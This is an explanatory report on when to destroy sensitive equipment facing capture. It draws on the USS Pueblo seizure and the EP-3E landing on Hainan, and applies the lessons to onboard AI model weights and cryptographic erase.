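# When to destroy sensitive equipment that may be about to be captured

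## What has to be decided, and why is the timing hard?

Emergency destruction is the hurried destruction of secret equipment, papers or data to keep them out of a captor's hands. Military ships and aircraft that carry secrets close to a hostile country usually have a plan for it. The plan mostly covers method, such as who burns which papers and who takes an axe to which machine, but somebody still has to decide when to start. The trigger is the order that starts the destruction or, in an automatic system, the rule or sensor reading that starts it. Starting too early destroys equipment the crew still needs, while starting too late lets the captor get the secrets. Engineers who put AI models on board vehicles and weapons have to make the same decision in advance, by choosing what should make such a machine erase itself.

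When armed boats approach a small intelligence ship in international waters, its captain cannot tell for some time whether they mean to harass the ship or board it. Commander Lloyd Bucher faced this problem aboard USS Pueblo, off the east coast of North Korea, in January 1968. *Spy Ship Pueblo* (Prados and Cheevers, 2014) describes the encounters leading up to the ship's capture. On 21 January a North Korean submarine chaser sailed close by and showed no hostile intent. On the 22nd two trawlers circled the ship, came so near that Bucher feared they would ram him, and then left. Around midday on the 23rd a submarine chaser and three torpedo boats closed in, this time to seize the ship. A captain who started burning his codes when he saw the trawlers would have ended his mission for nothing. Experience elsewhere also gave Bucher reason to wait. *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)* (Cox, 2018)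 reports that rival navies harassed each other's intelligence ships fairly regularly in those years, within limits that both sides understood.

### The two captures

On 23 January 1968 North Korean vessels surrounded, fired on and boarded the Pueblo, a barely armed US Navy ship that was eavesdropping on North Korean signals. One sailor died, the others spent 335 days in captivity, and North Korea still has the ship.

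On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The American pilot landed the damaged plane at Lingshui, a military airfield on the island, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days (Congressional Research Service, *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, 2001).

Bucher faced a threat that grew over about two hours, and he ordered destruction only when the boats opened fire. The EP-3E's commander, by contrast, went from a routine flight to a falling aircraft within minutes. He put his crew's lives first, which meant landing on the adversary's runway with secret material aboard. Cox remarks that after Hainan the Navy had to relearn many of the Pueblo's lessons about emergency destruction.

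The two cases are biased evidence, because in both the captor got most of the secrets. A crew that destroys its codes in a panic and then sails home leaves much less of a record, so the history probably makes waiting look worse than it is.

### Two errors that nobody can undo on the spot

A false alarm occurs when the crew or the machine itself destroys equipment that would not have been captured. A missed capture occurs when the captor takes the equipment before either has destroyed its secrets.

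The EP-3E case illustrates the harm a false alarm can do, even though capture did follow, because the crew destroyed things they turned out to need. The fullest account is the *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* by the Cryptologic Assessment Team, which the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA, the US agency for codes and signals intelligence) set up within a month of the landing. The crew disabled their own communications equipment and could not reach their commanders until after they had landed. Someone removed power from a satellite radio, which erased the frequencies in its memory, and the crew had also destroyed the document that listed them. They restored contact at Lingshui only because one officer remembered the frequency and nobody had yet wiped the radio's encryption device. In the same rush, somebody collected the pilots' emergency checklists along with the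 secret papers and destroyed those too, while the pilots were still struggling to fly the badly damaged aircraft. The team recommended that destruction procedures name the radios to spare until the crew no longer needs them.

The Pueblo's crew faced the same conflict in a cramped room. An operator was keeping open the link to the Navy's station at Kamiseya in Japan, which the crew needed to ask for help. Spare parts for two kinds of cipher machine lay under the operator's position. The NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) gives their location and a lack of time as the reasons nobody touched the parts, which North Korea then captured.

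Failing to destroy equipment before it is captured is as irreversible as destroying it, because the owner can't take back what the captor has already copied or taken apart. The owner can then only limit the harm, and how much depends largely on what the captor has taken.

### What there is to lose

An encryption device scrambles messages by a fixed method. The key is a short secret value that determines how the device varies that method, and without it nobody can read the messages, even if they have the device. American designers expect to lose devices. According to the NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, General Carter, then the agency's director, told a congressional subcommittee in March 1969 that the NSA assumes an enemy may get hold of the equipment and relies on keys that stay in use for no more than 24 hours.

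This makes the loss of a key unusually easy to recover from. After the landing on Hainan, US authorities replaced every key at risk within 15 hours, except a worldwide key for the Global Positioning System, which some 250,000 users shared and which took 11 days to replace. But a new key protects only new messages. The Pueblo still had keys for November and December 1967, which her crew should have destroyed by the middle of the following month. With those keys, anyone who had recorded American traffic in those two months could read it, and the NSA thought the Soviet Union capable of having done so.

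Replacing keys cannot undo the loss of intelligence equipment and papers, because the captured material shows an adversary which of its signals the other side can hear and how well the other side understands them. The Cryptologic Assessment Team complained that the whole approach to this material depended on never losing it. Crews were supposed to protect or destroy it, and there was no plan if they failed to do either.

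Software belongs with this second group. The EP-3E's most sensitive losses included a portable computer that could process 40 kinds of military and other data signals from around the world, and a laptop with signal-analysis tools. The team observed that American capabilities were moving from hardware to software. It wanted encryption and rapid disk overwriting to replace much of the destruction that crews had been attempting with an axe.

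An AI model is close to the extreme case of that shift. Its weights are the learned numbers that hold its abilities, and together with the architecture (the layout of the calculations) they are enough to run a copy. An onboard model is stored and run on the vehicle, robot or weapon itself, so anyone who captures the machine may capture the weights too. Captured weights resemble the EP-3E's laptops more than its keys. The owner of a lost key can make it worthless for future messages by the evening, but captured weights keep working for as long as the captor has a computer to run them on, even if the owner issues a better model to its own side.

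### Smashing, jettisoning and zeroization

Smashing is the oldest way to destroy equipment, and it works surprisingly poorly. NSA investigators later hit machines like the Pueblo's with sledgehammers and fire axes, as hard and as often as the crew had described. According to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), an excerpt from Jack Cheevers's history of the incident, the circuit boards largely withstood the blows, and the investigators could put some smashed components back together in as little as thirty minutes. The EP-3E's crew used a dull hatchet about 16 inches long on three laptops and probably destroyed one hard drive.

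Jettisoning is faster, but whether it works depends on where the crew is. The Pueblo was in water too shallow for jettisoning under the regulations, and the CIA reported that August that North Korean divers had recovered gear her crew threw overboard. Under the EP-3E squadron's rules, a crew about to ditch should let the secret material sink with the aircraft if the water is more than 6,000 feet deep, and destroy it first if the water is shallower. A crew in the same emergency would therefore need a trigger for destruction in one place but not a few miles further out.

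Zeroization means erasing secret data, usually keys, from a device so that nobody can recover it. The official US definition, given in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, includes altering the stored data as well as deleting it. Zeroizing the EP-3E's encryption devices meant overwriting the memory that held the 128-bit key several times with ones and zeros, and the Cryptologic Assessment Team rated this as 100 percent effective. Sixteen of these devices stayed on the aircraft, physically intact but without their keys.

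A related technique extends this to large amounts of data. The owner keeps the data encrypted and, in an emergency, erases only the key that unlocks it. NIST's *CE*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, calls this cryptographic erase. Erasing one short key makes a whole disk or set of model weights unreadable, provided that no readable copy remains elsewhere in the machine.

Zeroization is much quicker than the axe. It also leaves the hardware intact, so a false alarm does less lasting harm, because someone with a fresh key can load it and put the device back into service. This doesn't help much if the crew has just burned its spare keys, or if the device is on an unmanned vehicle hundreds of miles from anyone who could supply one. The speed also leaves less time to stop if the threat passes. A captain whose men are destroying a stack of papers can stop them when the boats turn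 away and save the half that remains, but he can't stop a wipe that has already finished.

### Warning time and destruction time

Warning time runs from the first usable sign of danger to the loss of control over the equipment. Destruction time is how long it takes to destroy the secrets once someone gives the order. As an invented example, suppose a ship has 60 minutes of warning and destroying everything takes 40.

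| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | First usable sign of danger |
| 20 | Last moment at which destruction can start and still finish in time |
| 30 | The commander gives the order |
| 60 | The captor takes control |
| 70 | Destruction would have finished |

The commander in this example gives the order half an hour before the boarding, but the destruction takes ten minutes longer than that. A trigger works only if it leaves enough time to finish the destruction.

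Real commanders know neither number, and they tend to be optimistic about the second. The NSA estimated that the Pueblo's crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher equipment. They spent 15 to 20 of those minutes on a single machine and its four sets of rotors, the wired wheels that do the scrambling. The ship carried ten cipher machines, so destroying them one after another at that pace would have taken at least two and a half hours. This estimate is crude because the machines differed and several men worked at once, but the room was too crowded for them to swing a sledgehammer or fire axe properly. They reached the last machine after the North Koreans had boarded.

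The length of the warning also depends partly on the crew. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) cites an NSA finding that qualified linguists would have known 20 minutes before the first shots that the patrol boats were manoeuvring to fire, because the North Koreans were discussing it by radio in plain speech. The Pueblo had two Korean linguists, but their Korean was too rusty to follow fast military talk. The radio talk was therefore of no use to Bucher, which is why the definition counts the warning only from the first usable sign.

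The end of the interval is also unclear, because a crew can lose the ability to destroy things well before it loses the ship or aircraft. On the Pueblo, the burning of papers practically stopped when gunfire wounded several men, about 30 minutes before the boarding. On the EP-3E, most of the work ended when the commander told everyone to strap in for landing. If a plan assumes that destruction can continue until the captor arrives, the crew may have less time than the plan requires.

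The timing is hard because the commander gains evidence as he loses time to act on it. At minute 20 the boats may still only be circling, and an order to destroy would be largely a guess. By minute 59 the boarding party is at the rail, but only a destruction that takes a minute or less can still succeed. The longer destruction takes, the earlier the commander must decide and the less he knows when he does. Faster destruction reduces the risk of both destroying equipment needlessly and losing it intact, because the commander can wait for better evidence and still finish. The EP-3E had a fast method for destroying its encryption devices but nothing comparable for its laptops and papers. The Cryptologic Assessment Team rated the damage to American codes as low, partly because the keys were quickly replaced, and the damage to tactical eavesdropping on China as medium.

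## When did the Pueblo's commander order destruction, and what did waiting cost?

Commander Bucher ordered his crew to destroy the ship's classified material at about 1:30 p.m., when a North Korean submarine chaser fired its first salvo. This was about an hour after the North Koreans first threatened to open fire and about an hour before they boarded. Whether he waited too long depends on what he could have known before the shooting started and how much more his men could have destroyed if they had begun sooner.

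### The timeline of 23 January

The most detailed timeline is in *Massie v. Government of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a suit by crew members and Bucher's widow. North Korea never answered the suit, so nobody contested the evidence. Two CIA chronologies, *Chronology of Events Concerning the Seizure of the USS Pueblo* (1968) and *Chronology of Action Regarding the Pueblo*, give the times of the ship's radio messages. Bucher gave his own account in *Special Bucher Pueblo* (1989). The table combines these accounts, in Korean time, with what Mobley found in NSA files about the North Korean side. SC-35 is the submarine chaser that led the operation.

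| Time | Event | What Bucher knew | What he did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12:00 | SC-35 approaches | Its guns are manned and point at his ship | Coastal radar has tracked a ship in his area since the previous afternoon, and North Korean radio now calls it an "enemy ship" |
| 12:12 | SC-35 asks his nationality, and he raises the US flag | The flag causes a flurry on SC-35's bridge | North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president two days earlier |
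| 12:27 | SC-35 signals "Heave to or I will open fire" as three torpedo boats approach | He is in international waters and has already stopped | Whether the threat is a bluff |
| 12:35 to about 1:15 | The torpedo boats surround him, two fighters circle, and an armed boarding party comes close | The North Koreans are ready to put men aboard | Senior commanders ashore are probably directing the boats |
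| About 1:10 | North Korean crews talk by radio about manoeuvring to fire | Nothing of this | The boats mean to shoot |
| About 1:30 | SC-35 fires on the fleeing ship, and Bucher orders destruction | The attack is real and he has wounded men | How much secret material is aboard |
| 1:34 | He stops, then follows the boats slowly toward Wonsan | The heavy guns have gone quiet | How much his men still have to destroy |
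| About 2:00 | He stops again or turns back to sea, and gunfire kills a sailor | Destruction is going very slowly | No aircraft has taken off to help him |
| 2:32 | The North Koreans board | Destruction is incomplete | Which keys and papers have survived |

The sources agree more closely on the order of events than on their exact times. *The USS Pueblo* (2013), an article on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, gives 1:28 as the time of the ship's warning that the North Koreans meant to open fire. The CIA's chronology of events gives 1:29, but the agency's chronology of action gives 1:18. According to the District Court, Bucher stopped the ship at 1:34, soon after the first salvo, so the firing probably began at about 1:30.

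The District Court puts the boarding at 2:32, Cox puts it at about 2:30, and Bucher remembered it as "about 1445". According to the CIA's list, the ship reported at 1:45 that North Koreans were boarding. That report can't refer to the final boarding, because the ship kept transmitting until 2:32. Mobley also found that at 2:08 SC-35 received "orders from the top" to go farther in toward Wonsan before boarding.

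The District Court puts the second stop at about 2:30, which looks too late. It connects that stop with the gunfire that killed Fireman Duane Hodges, but at 2:10 the ship had already reported a man with his leg blown off. The NSA found that gunfire almost completely stopped the burning of papers half an hour before the boarding, which also fits a time near 2:00. The District Court and Cox describe the manoeuvre as a stop, but Bucher wrote that he swung the ship back toward the open sea.

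### Why he waited

Part of Bucher's job was to find out how North Korea would respond to an unarmed surveillance ship off its coast. He was therefore there to observe any hostile response, and he had orders not to make it worse. Rear Admiral Frank Johnson, who commanded US naval forces in Japan and supervised the mission, advised him not to show "any aggressive intent" if North Korean or Soviet vessels harassed him, according to Time's *The Pueblo*. Johnson also warned him not to "start a war", according to an article in his defence published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers.

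Bucher had little reason to expect an attack. NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, part of a history of American spy ships, recounts that the Pueblo's sister ship Banner had sailed the same route about a year earlier, and that the North Koreans harassed her without stopping her work. Cox adds that nobody had forcibly boarded a US Navy ship in peacetime since 1807. The official assessments Bucher received rated the threat "low" and the mission "routine". A captain who knew this would reasonably think that a threat to fire was much more likely to be harassment than the start of a capture.

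But the rating was poor evidence, because the planners had assumed that North Korea would follow the rules that the Soviet Union and China observed at sea. Bucher later learned that Lieutenant Commander Richard MacKinnon, who worked on Korean intelligence for the Pacific Fleet, had twice concluded that the mission was too risky but had failed to persuade his superiors. In December 1967 the NSA sent the military a message listing North Korean provocations, but Mobley points out that it did not contain the word "warning". Nobody told Bucher about the raid to kill the South Korean president, although it had been on the front pages of American newspapers. He came to believe that the raid had set off the attack on his ship.

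So Bucher waited partly because his superiors had given him a wrong estimate of the risk. That excuse is weaker for one o'clock than for noon, because by one he had read a threat to fire, watched several boats surround him and seen armed men approach his bow, and he still thought it was a bluff. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told the Navy's court of inquiry that the North Koreans might have mistaken his ship for a South Korean one and would leave once they realized she was American. They did attack South Korean ships, and their artillery had sunk one the year before. But Bucher had raised the American flag before the first threat to fire, so he should have found this theory much less likely after 12:27.

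The commander ordered the crew to "prepare for emergency destruction" fairly early in the incident, according to *Cryptologic-Cryptographic Damage Assessment USS Pueblo, AGER-2*, NSA's final review of the losses. The crew then held off destroying anything until the shooting began. Preparation could have saved a good deal of time later, for instance by getting papers sorted and bagged before the firing started. It evidently did not go far, because the men ran short of weighted bags during the destruction and stuffed papers into laundry bags and mattress covers.

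### General quarters and the men in the wrong places

Bucher put off general quarters, the order that sends everyone on a warship to an assigned battle post, because he thought men rushing to their posts might provoke the North Koreans, which he had orders not to do. Instead, he chose a modified state of readiness below decks and let only the bridge watch come up, so that the ship would look lightly manned.

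The plan for emergency destruction assumed that the crew would be at general quarters, so it gave each task to someone who would already be in the right place. When the destruction order came, Cox writes, the right people were not there. By not calling general quarters, so that the ship would look harmless, Bucher had made the destruction take longer, probably without meaning to. The boats could not have seen men moving below decks, so a plan that separated the destruction team from the gun crews might have let him station the team early and unnoticed. The crew had also had little chance to practise, because heavy seas and ice had kept most of them sick in their bunks when they were not on watch or chipping ice.

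Bucher also had to decide when to order destruction without knowing how long it would take. The Navy had decided that he had no "need to know" what was in the research room, where Lieutenant Stephen Harris's detachment did the eavesdropping. The chain of command between the two officers was unclear, and no secure line connected the room to the bridge. During the attack Bucher was assured that the destruction was going well. The NSA found that the men in the room had started smashing and burning five or six minutes before the bridge's order reached them.

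### Twenty minutes of lost warning

In the NSA's view, qualified linguists would have understood the boats' intentions 20 minutes before the first shots, at about 1:10. Bucher had already seen several threats by then, but the missed warning would have been better evidence. A signal flag that threatens gunfire is meant to frighten the captain who reads it, and it may well be a bluff. The North Korean crews had no such reason to exaggerate when they talked to each other about getting into position to fire.

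Bucher probably would not have gained the full 20 minutes, but perhaps 15. A linguist would have had to understand the talk, someone would have had to carry the message to the bridge, and Bucher would have had to believe it. The talk was still the best warning available, because no one else could have warned him in time. According to Mobley, nearly everything American stations and aircraft learned from intercepted North Korean communications became available only hours or days after the capture.

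His superiors could not have made the decision for him either. According to the times in the CIA's chronology of action, the ship's message that the boats planned to open fire took 28 minutes to reach the Pentagon. President Johnson heard of the incident at 4:25 p.m. Korean time, nearly two hours after the boarding.

### What the crew managed to destroy

The NSA estimated that North Korea got between 50 and 80 percent of the secret documents. The range is wide because the crew had torn up some of the paper and scattered it about the deck, and nobody knew how much the captors could piece together. Later accounts often repeat the 80 percent figure, which is the top of the range. The agency thought the crew had put only about 5 percent of the intercept equipment, the receivers and recorders used for eavesdropping, beyond repair or use. Mobley similarly says that 95 percent of the cryptologic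 equipment, which includes both code and eavesdropping gear, survived.

The ship had far too much paper aboard, including about 8,000 messages copied from a naval intelligence broadcast, many of them about Southeast Asia and unrelated to the ship's mission. The crew kept secret papers in two places, the research room and an office that also held duplicates and surplus files. They burned what they could in two or three trash cans in the passageway. They put almost everything from the office into bags to throw overboard, but only one bag went over the side.

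In the small research room, up to eleven men shared a few axes and sledgehammers. They battered the front panels of the equipment, and the damage jammed the sets in their racks. When the men realized that the insides were mostly intact, they tried to pull the sets out to finish destroying them but could not.

The NSA estimated that the crew spent only 20 to 40 minutes destroying papers, although about an hour passed between the order and the boarding. The crew may have started slowly, or the estimate may leave out the time after 2:00, when gunfire had wounded several of the men burning paper. In either case, the crew seems to have lost much of that hour.

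### Would an earlier order have saved much?

We can make a rough calculation by assuming that the crew's average pace stayed the same as in the actual hour and only the time of the order changed.

| Time of the order | Minutes before boarding | Papers destroyed | Intercept equipment destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30, the actual order | 62 | 20–50% | 5% |
| 1:10, when qualified linguists could have warned | 82 | 26–66% | 7% |
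| 12:27, the first threat to fire | 125 | 40–100% | 10% |

The timing of the order hardly mattered for the intercept equipment. At that pace the crew would have needed about twenty hours to destroy it, so Bucher would have had to give the order on the evening of 22 January, when nothing more alarming than two fishing trawlers had come near the ship that day. Even thorough destruction might have achieved little. The NSA judged that the crew's damage to this equipment probably made a negligible difference, because the North Koreans also captured spare parts and maintenance manuals intact and could question the operators.

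It is less clear whether an earlier order would have given the crew time to destroy the cipher machines. Destroying all ten one at a time, at the pace of the first, would have taken at least two and a half hours, and an order at 12:27 would have left a little over two. With several men working at once, the crew might have damaged all of them, though the NSA's later tests with hammers and axes suggest that the circuit boards would have survived much of the battering.

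The delay probably mattered most for paper documents. The estimate for an order at 12:27 may be too low, since nobody was shooting before 1:30. Bucher had bought a small incinerator, but it was exposed to gunfire. The crew could have used it an hour earlier, although it was slow with thick publications and the North Koreans might have guessed from the smoke what was going on. If the work lasted only 20 to 40 minutes, the crew destroyed paper faster than the rate used in the estimate, and would have destroyed more than estimated in an extra hour. A fair guess is that the crew would have destroyed a large part of the documents North Korea captured if Bucher had given the order at the first threat, and a modest part if he had given it at 1:10.

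The loss of the keys had less to do with when the order came or how fast the crew could destroy things. For January to March the ship carried 15 single-page key lists and six books of 34 cards each, along with some minor codes. The crew could have burned most of these in a wastebasket within minutes, keeping only what the radio link needed. They did destroy some keys, but they could not remember which, so the NSA had to assume that North Korea had them all. The US Post Office had failed to deliver the list authorising the crew to destroy the expired keys for November and December, and it had gone back to its sender, but Navy rules required the crew to destroy those keys without waiting for it.

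The ship also carried four KG-14 cipher machines for which it had no keys and no use. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) concluded that the destruction might have gone better without all the expired and surplus material. The crew could have got rid of this material at the first threat, or before leaving port, and would have lost nothing if the boats had then gone home. Destroying everything at 12:27 would have been a much more serious mistake if the alarm had proved false. The Navy had planned about three and a half weeks of eavesdropping, and the mission would have ended roughly halfway through.

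More time would have done little to keep North Korea from getting the bags. With another hour, the crew could have thrown more overboard, but the water was so shallow that North Korean divers would probably have recovered some of it.

### Trying to gain time after the order

Once the shooting started, Bucher tried to gain time. He stopped the ship at 1:34, which silenced the heavy guns, although sporadic machine-gun fire continued. He then followed the North Koreans at about four knots, a third of his top speed, so that his men could keep working. This seems to have been the most useful thing he did for the destruction that afternoon, because it gave the crew close to half an hour without heavy fire.

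When Bucher next tried to gain time, by stopping again or turning for the open sea, SC-35 closed in and fired. The shells killed Hodges and wounded several others, including some who had been burning papers. Bucher later wrote that he wondered whether the little time he gained had been worth it. For the destruction effort it almost certainly was not, because he gained a few minutes and lost some of the men who were destroying material.

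Cox reports that the crew also drew fire as soon as they tried to throw things out of the portholes. The North Koreans may have wanted to stop the jettisoning, but their motive is uncertain because they also shot at men who showed themselves briefly for other reasons. Either way, the gunfire probably helps to explain why only one bag went over the side. There is no proof that smoke from the burning papers provoked the shooting. Bucher mentions smoke only as filling the passageways, and the District Court attributes the first salvo to his refusal to obey North Korean instructions.

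Scuttling the ship would have taken about two hours, and flooding the generators would have cut off the radios. Bucher also wanted the ship intact in case rescuers arrived, since the Navy's station at Kamiseya had told him that help was on the way. The hope of rescue was a sensible reason to keep the radio link and its cipher machine working, but the first aircraft did not leave Okinawa until 4:11 p.m., and Air Force commanders concluded that suitably armed planes could not reach him before dark.

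### The court of inquiry and the case for Bucher

A Navy court of inquiry made up of five admirals opened in California on 20 January 1969, four weeks after North Korea released the crew. It recommended that Bucher face a court-martial on five counts:

- letting the North Koreans take his ship when he could still have fought back
- not taking prompt and forceful protective measures
- obeying the order to follow the boats toward port
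- failing to complete the destruction of secret material and letting it fall into North Korean hands
- failing to make sure before sailing that his crew was organized and trained for emergency destruction

None of these counts specifically concerns when the commander ordered the destruction. The count about protective measures comes closest and could cover the delay, but the admirals seem to have cared more about his failure to fight.

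The court also wanted Harris court-martialled for failing to tell Bucher about his detachment's deficiencies, failing to train it and failing to finish the destruction. It proposed a letter of admonition for the executive officer, Lieutenant Edward Murphy. Papers Past's *Bucher Trial Quashed*, a newspaper report from the time, says this was because he had not organized and led the crew that day, especially in emergency destruction. The court proposed letters of reprimand for Admiral Johnson and for Captain Everett Gladding, who headed the Naval Security Group's activity in Japan, because they had not planned properly for the mission or made sure that the ship could destroy its secret material.

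Admiral John Hyland, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, reviewed the findings. His endorsement called the decision not to fight "incredible, shocking, and unforgivable", but he recommended letters of reprimand for Bucher and Harris instead of trials. He also wanted to drop the most serious charge against Johnson, which encouraged the public suspicion that the Navy was blaming a junior officer for its own planning. Hyland conceded that the research detachment was "not as well trained and ready as it should have been".

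In May 1969 the Secretary of the Navy, John Chafee, announced that no one would face discipline, without ruling on whether Bucher or Harris was guilty. He said of the crew, "They have suffered enough." He dropped the actions against Johnson and Gladding because too many people shared the blame for failing to foresee the attack. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, from its documentary history of the period, records that this closed the matter for the Navy. Chafee's decision did not settle whether Bucher should have ordered destruction sooner.

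Bucher's strongest defense is that he was poorly equipped. He told the court that he had asked in writing for a rapid-destruction system and that the Navy had refused because of the cost. He had also looked for dynamite in Japan without success. The $1,300 for the incinerator came out of the crew's recreation fund. He defended his decision not to fight by pointing out that his two machine guns stood unprotected under frozen covers, and that anyone who tried to man them would have died before firing many shots. When Hyland later gave him "a completely failing grade", Bucher asked what grade the forces that never came to help him deserved.

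His defenders also play down the damage from the capture. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, no evidence has surfaced of harm to American security, and in 1969 the NSA judged that the loss of the cipher machines posed no threat to future communications. That judgment assumed that the Soviet Union would not have the keys. In 1985 American investigators uncovered a spy ring around John Walker, a Navy man who had been selling keys to the Soviet Union for many years. According to Unredacted, the NSA concluded in a later history of the incident that, with the Pueblo's material, the Soviets had everything they needed to read certain naval communications. The loss of the surviving machines was therefore more serious than the agency first believed, but they were also among the items that an earlier order was least likely to keep from being captured.

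## Why did the EP-3 pilot land on Hainan, and what did that do to the destruction effort?

Lieutenant Shane Osborn landed on Hainan because he thought it was the only choice likely to keep all 24 people aboard alive. He had ordered emergency destruction within minutes of the collision, whereas Commander Bucher on the Pueblo didn't order it until an hour after the first threat to open fire. China still got the aircraft's two most sensitive computers and a large volume of secret papers, largely because Osborn gave the order when he expected to come down in the sea, and most of the crew did not find out when he decided to land instead.

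### The timeline of 1 April

The joint damage assessment by the U.S. Navy and NSA has the best timeline and draws on two rounds of interviews with the whole crew. It uses Greenwich time, marked Z, eight hours behind local time on Hainan.

| Time | Minutes from collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0043Z | −22 | Linguists on the EP-3E begin to hear fighters at Lingshui preparing to take off |
| 0055Z | −10 | The crew sees two fighters and soon turns for home, earlier than planned |
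| 0102Z | −3 | One fighter makes the first of three close approaches |
| 0105Z | 0 | The fighter hits the left outer propeller, and the EP-3E rolls almost upside down and falls |
| Soon after | | Osborn tells the crew to prepare to bail out, then to prepare to ditch and begin emergency destruction |
| 0113Z | 8 | The crew sends a distress call by secure satellite radio |
| 0134Z | 29 | The aircraft lands at Lingshui |
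| 0141Z | 36 | The crew reports the landing to its commanders |
| About 0200Z | 55 | Osborn orders the crew off the aircraft |

The Chinese government gave similar times, putting the collision at 9:07 a.m. local time and the landing at 9:33, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Intercept's *Burn After Reading*, an article based on a leaked copy of the assessment and on interviews with two of the crew, puts the gap at about 40 minutes. That is probably too long, since Osborn also remembered the flight to Hainan as taking half an hour.

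The collision was the first usable sign of danger. It came 29 minutes before the landing and 55 minutes before the crew lost control of the aircraft. The crew had learned 22 minutes before the collision that fighters were coming, but that gave them little reason to start destroying anything. The United States flew about 200 reconnaissance missions a year in the region, and Chinese fighters had been flying out to observe them for years. A crew that destroyed its secrets whenever fighters appeared would have completed very few missions.

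Accounts differ on when the destruction began. Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* says that the crew started as soon as Osborn decided to land on Hainan. A crew member told The Intercept the same, and thought this left about 20 minutes. The U.S. Navy and NSA assessment puts the start earlier, at the order to prepare for ditching. The difference may be only a few minutes, because by 0113Z the aircraft was already flying north-west, roughly toward Hainan. But it matters whether the crew expected to ditch or to land when they started, and the assessment fits better with what they did. Several stowed secret material, expecting it to be lost at sea, which would have made no sense if they had known they were about to land in China.

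### Osborn's options

The collision tore off the aircraft's nose and damaged two propellers and an engine. The EP-3E fell more than 8,000 feet before Osborn regained partial control, and another 6,000 before he regained full control. He had no airspeed indicator and no flaps, the wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly enough to land normally. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), an oral history of the crisis, he says he had to use all his strength to hold the controls hard to the right.

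| Option | What it meant for the crew | What it meant for the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Bail out | They would land in the sea, miles apart, and some would probably die | The aircraft would crash into the sea with everything aboard |
| Ditch | Osborn expected everyone to die | The material would sink with the aircraft, out of reach if the water was deep enough |
| Land on Hainan, about 70 miles away | This gave them the best chance of survival | China would get whatever the crew had not destroyed |
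| Try for Vietnam, about 180 miles away | They would spend much longer in an aircraft that might break up | The crew would have more time for destruction, and China would not get the aircraft |

Osborn's first thought, while the aircraft was still diving, was to bail out. Nick Mellos, the senior flight engineer, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that jumping from 10,000 feet would have scattered the crew over a radius of 12 miles. They might then have been lost at sea, as the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was. Chinese officials said Wang had parachuted from his jet, and Mellos also saw a parachute. China searched for 14 days in waves about three metres high, with over a hundred ship missions and as many flights, and never found him. The American crew would have needed rescue from the same sea, far from any American ship or base.

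Ditching would have kept the crew together, but Osborn did not think the aircraft would survive it. He told The Intercept that the EP-3E's fuel made it 30,000 pounds too heavy for a normal landing, and that ditching "would have killed us all". The investigators agreed that the crew's chances in a ditching were low. Landing was also dangerous, because he did not know until the final approach whether the nose wheel would come down. He had to land with two engines shut down and estimate his airspeed from GPS, according to The Aviationist's *The Hainan Island Incident* (2026), an interview with the third pilot, Jeff Vignery.

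### Should he have tried for Vietnam?

Some military people thought Osborn should have put the secrets first. The criticism came up again in 2014, when he ran for the US Senate. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told a Nebraska newspaper that Osborn should have ditched the aircraft or taken it "anyplace but China". When The Intercept later interviewed van Tol, he was more hesitant to second-guess a pilot who had been on the scene. But he still thought Osborn had an obligation to protect the secrets better, and that landing in Vietnam might have been possible.

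At the 240 knots the crew gave in its distress call, Hainan was about 18 minutes away and Vietnam about 45. Flying on to Vietnam would have helped protect the secrets, because the crew would have had roughly 25 more minutes in the air and could have kept throwing material into the sea for twice as long. The crew would still have needed to destroy material, though, since some of the secret papers concerned Vietnam.

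Osborn replied that he did not have those minutes. In an interview about two years after the collision, which appears in Station HYPO's *Lt. Shane Osborn*, he said that the aircraft was barely under control and might have broken apart if he had not landed at once. The damage that technicians later found supports his account. A radio antenna wire had broken loose and wound itself around the left side of the tail. When they removed it, the left elevator, one of the hinged surfaces that raise and lower the nose, fell to the ground because only the wire had been holding it on. The wire might have held as far as Vietnam, but Osborn was right to think that every extra minute was dangerous.

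The squadron's plan also put the crew's safety ahead of destruction, so van Tol's objection is partly to the plan. A navy could decide that some secrets are worth a crew's lives, but it would have to say so before the flight, and the Navy had said the opposite. The secrets on this aircraft were probably not worth it, as the damage was later rated medium at worst. Osborn could not have known that rating when he decided to land, but he knew that his surveillance equipment was old and that the aircraft was two weeks away from a major upgrade.

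Most official judgements of the landing were favourable. The U.S. Navy and NSA credited "superb airmanship and teamwork" with saving the crew and an $80 million aircraft, and Osborn received the Distinguished Flying Cross. Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who was then the US ambassador in Beijing, told The Wire China that the embassy thought the crew had done the right thing. The official-looking Navy memo that Osborn handed out during his 2014 Senate campaign deserves no weight as an endorsement. It backed his account, but it came from a friend and not from the Navy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Osborn Senate Campaign Misrepresented Memo About Military Record*.

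### The 6,000-foot rule

Under the squadron's emergency action plan, crews could let secret material sink with the aircraft only in water more than 6,000 feet deep. They had to destroy the material before ditching in shallower water or landing in hostile territory.

The rule is sensible in principle, because a crew about to hit the water has more urgent things to do than destroy equipment, and few adversaries can search a wreck more than a mile down. But it makes the right action depend on a prediction of where the aircraft will end up, and Osborn's prediction changed twice within minutes. It also calls for opposite actions in cases that look much the same from the cabin. Under the rule, the crew should throw out a satchel of secret papers if the aircraft is going to land in China, but leave it where it is and strap in if the aircraft is going to ditch in deep water.

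Even a crew that was certain of ditching might not have known which half of the rule applied. The aircraft was flying toward an island at four nautical miles a minute, and the sea generally gets shallower toward land, so someone would have had to work out where the aircraft would come down and how deep the water was there.

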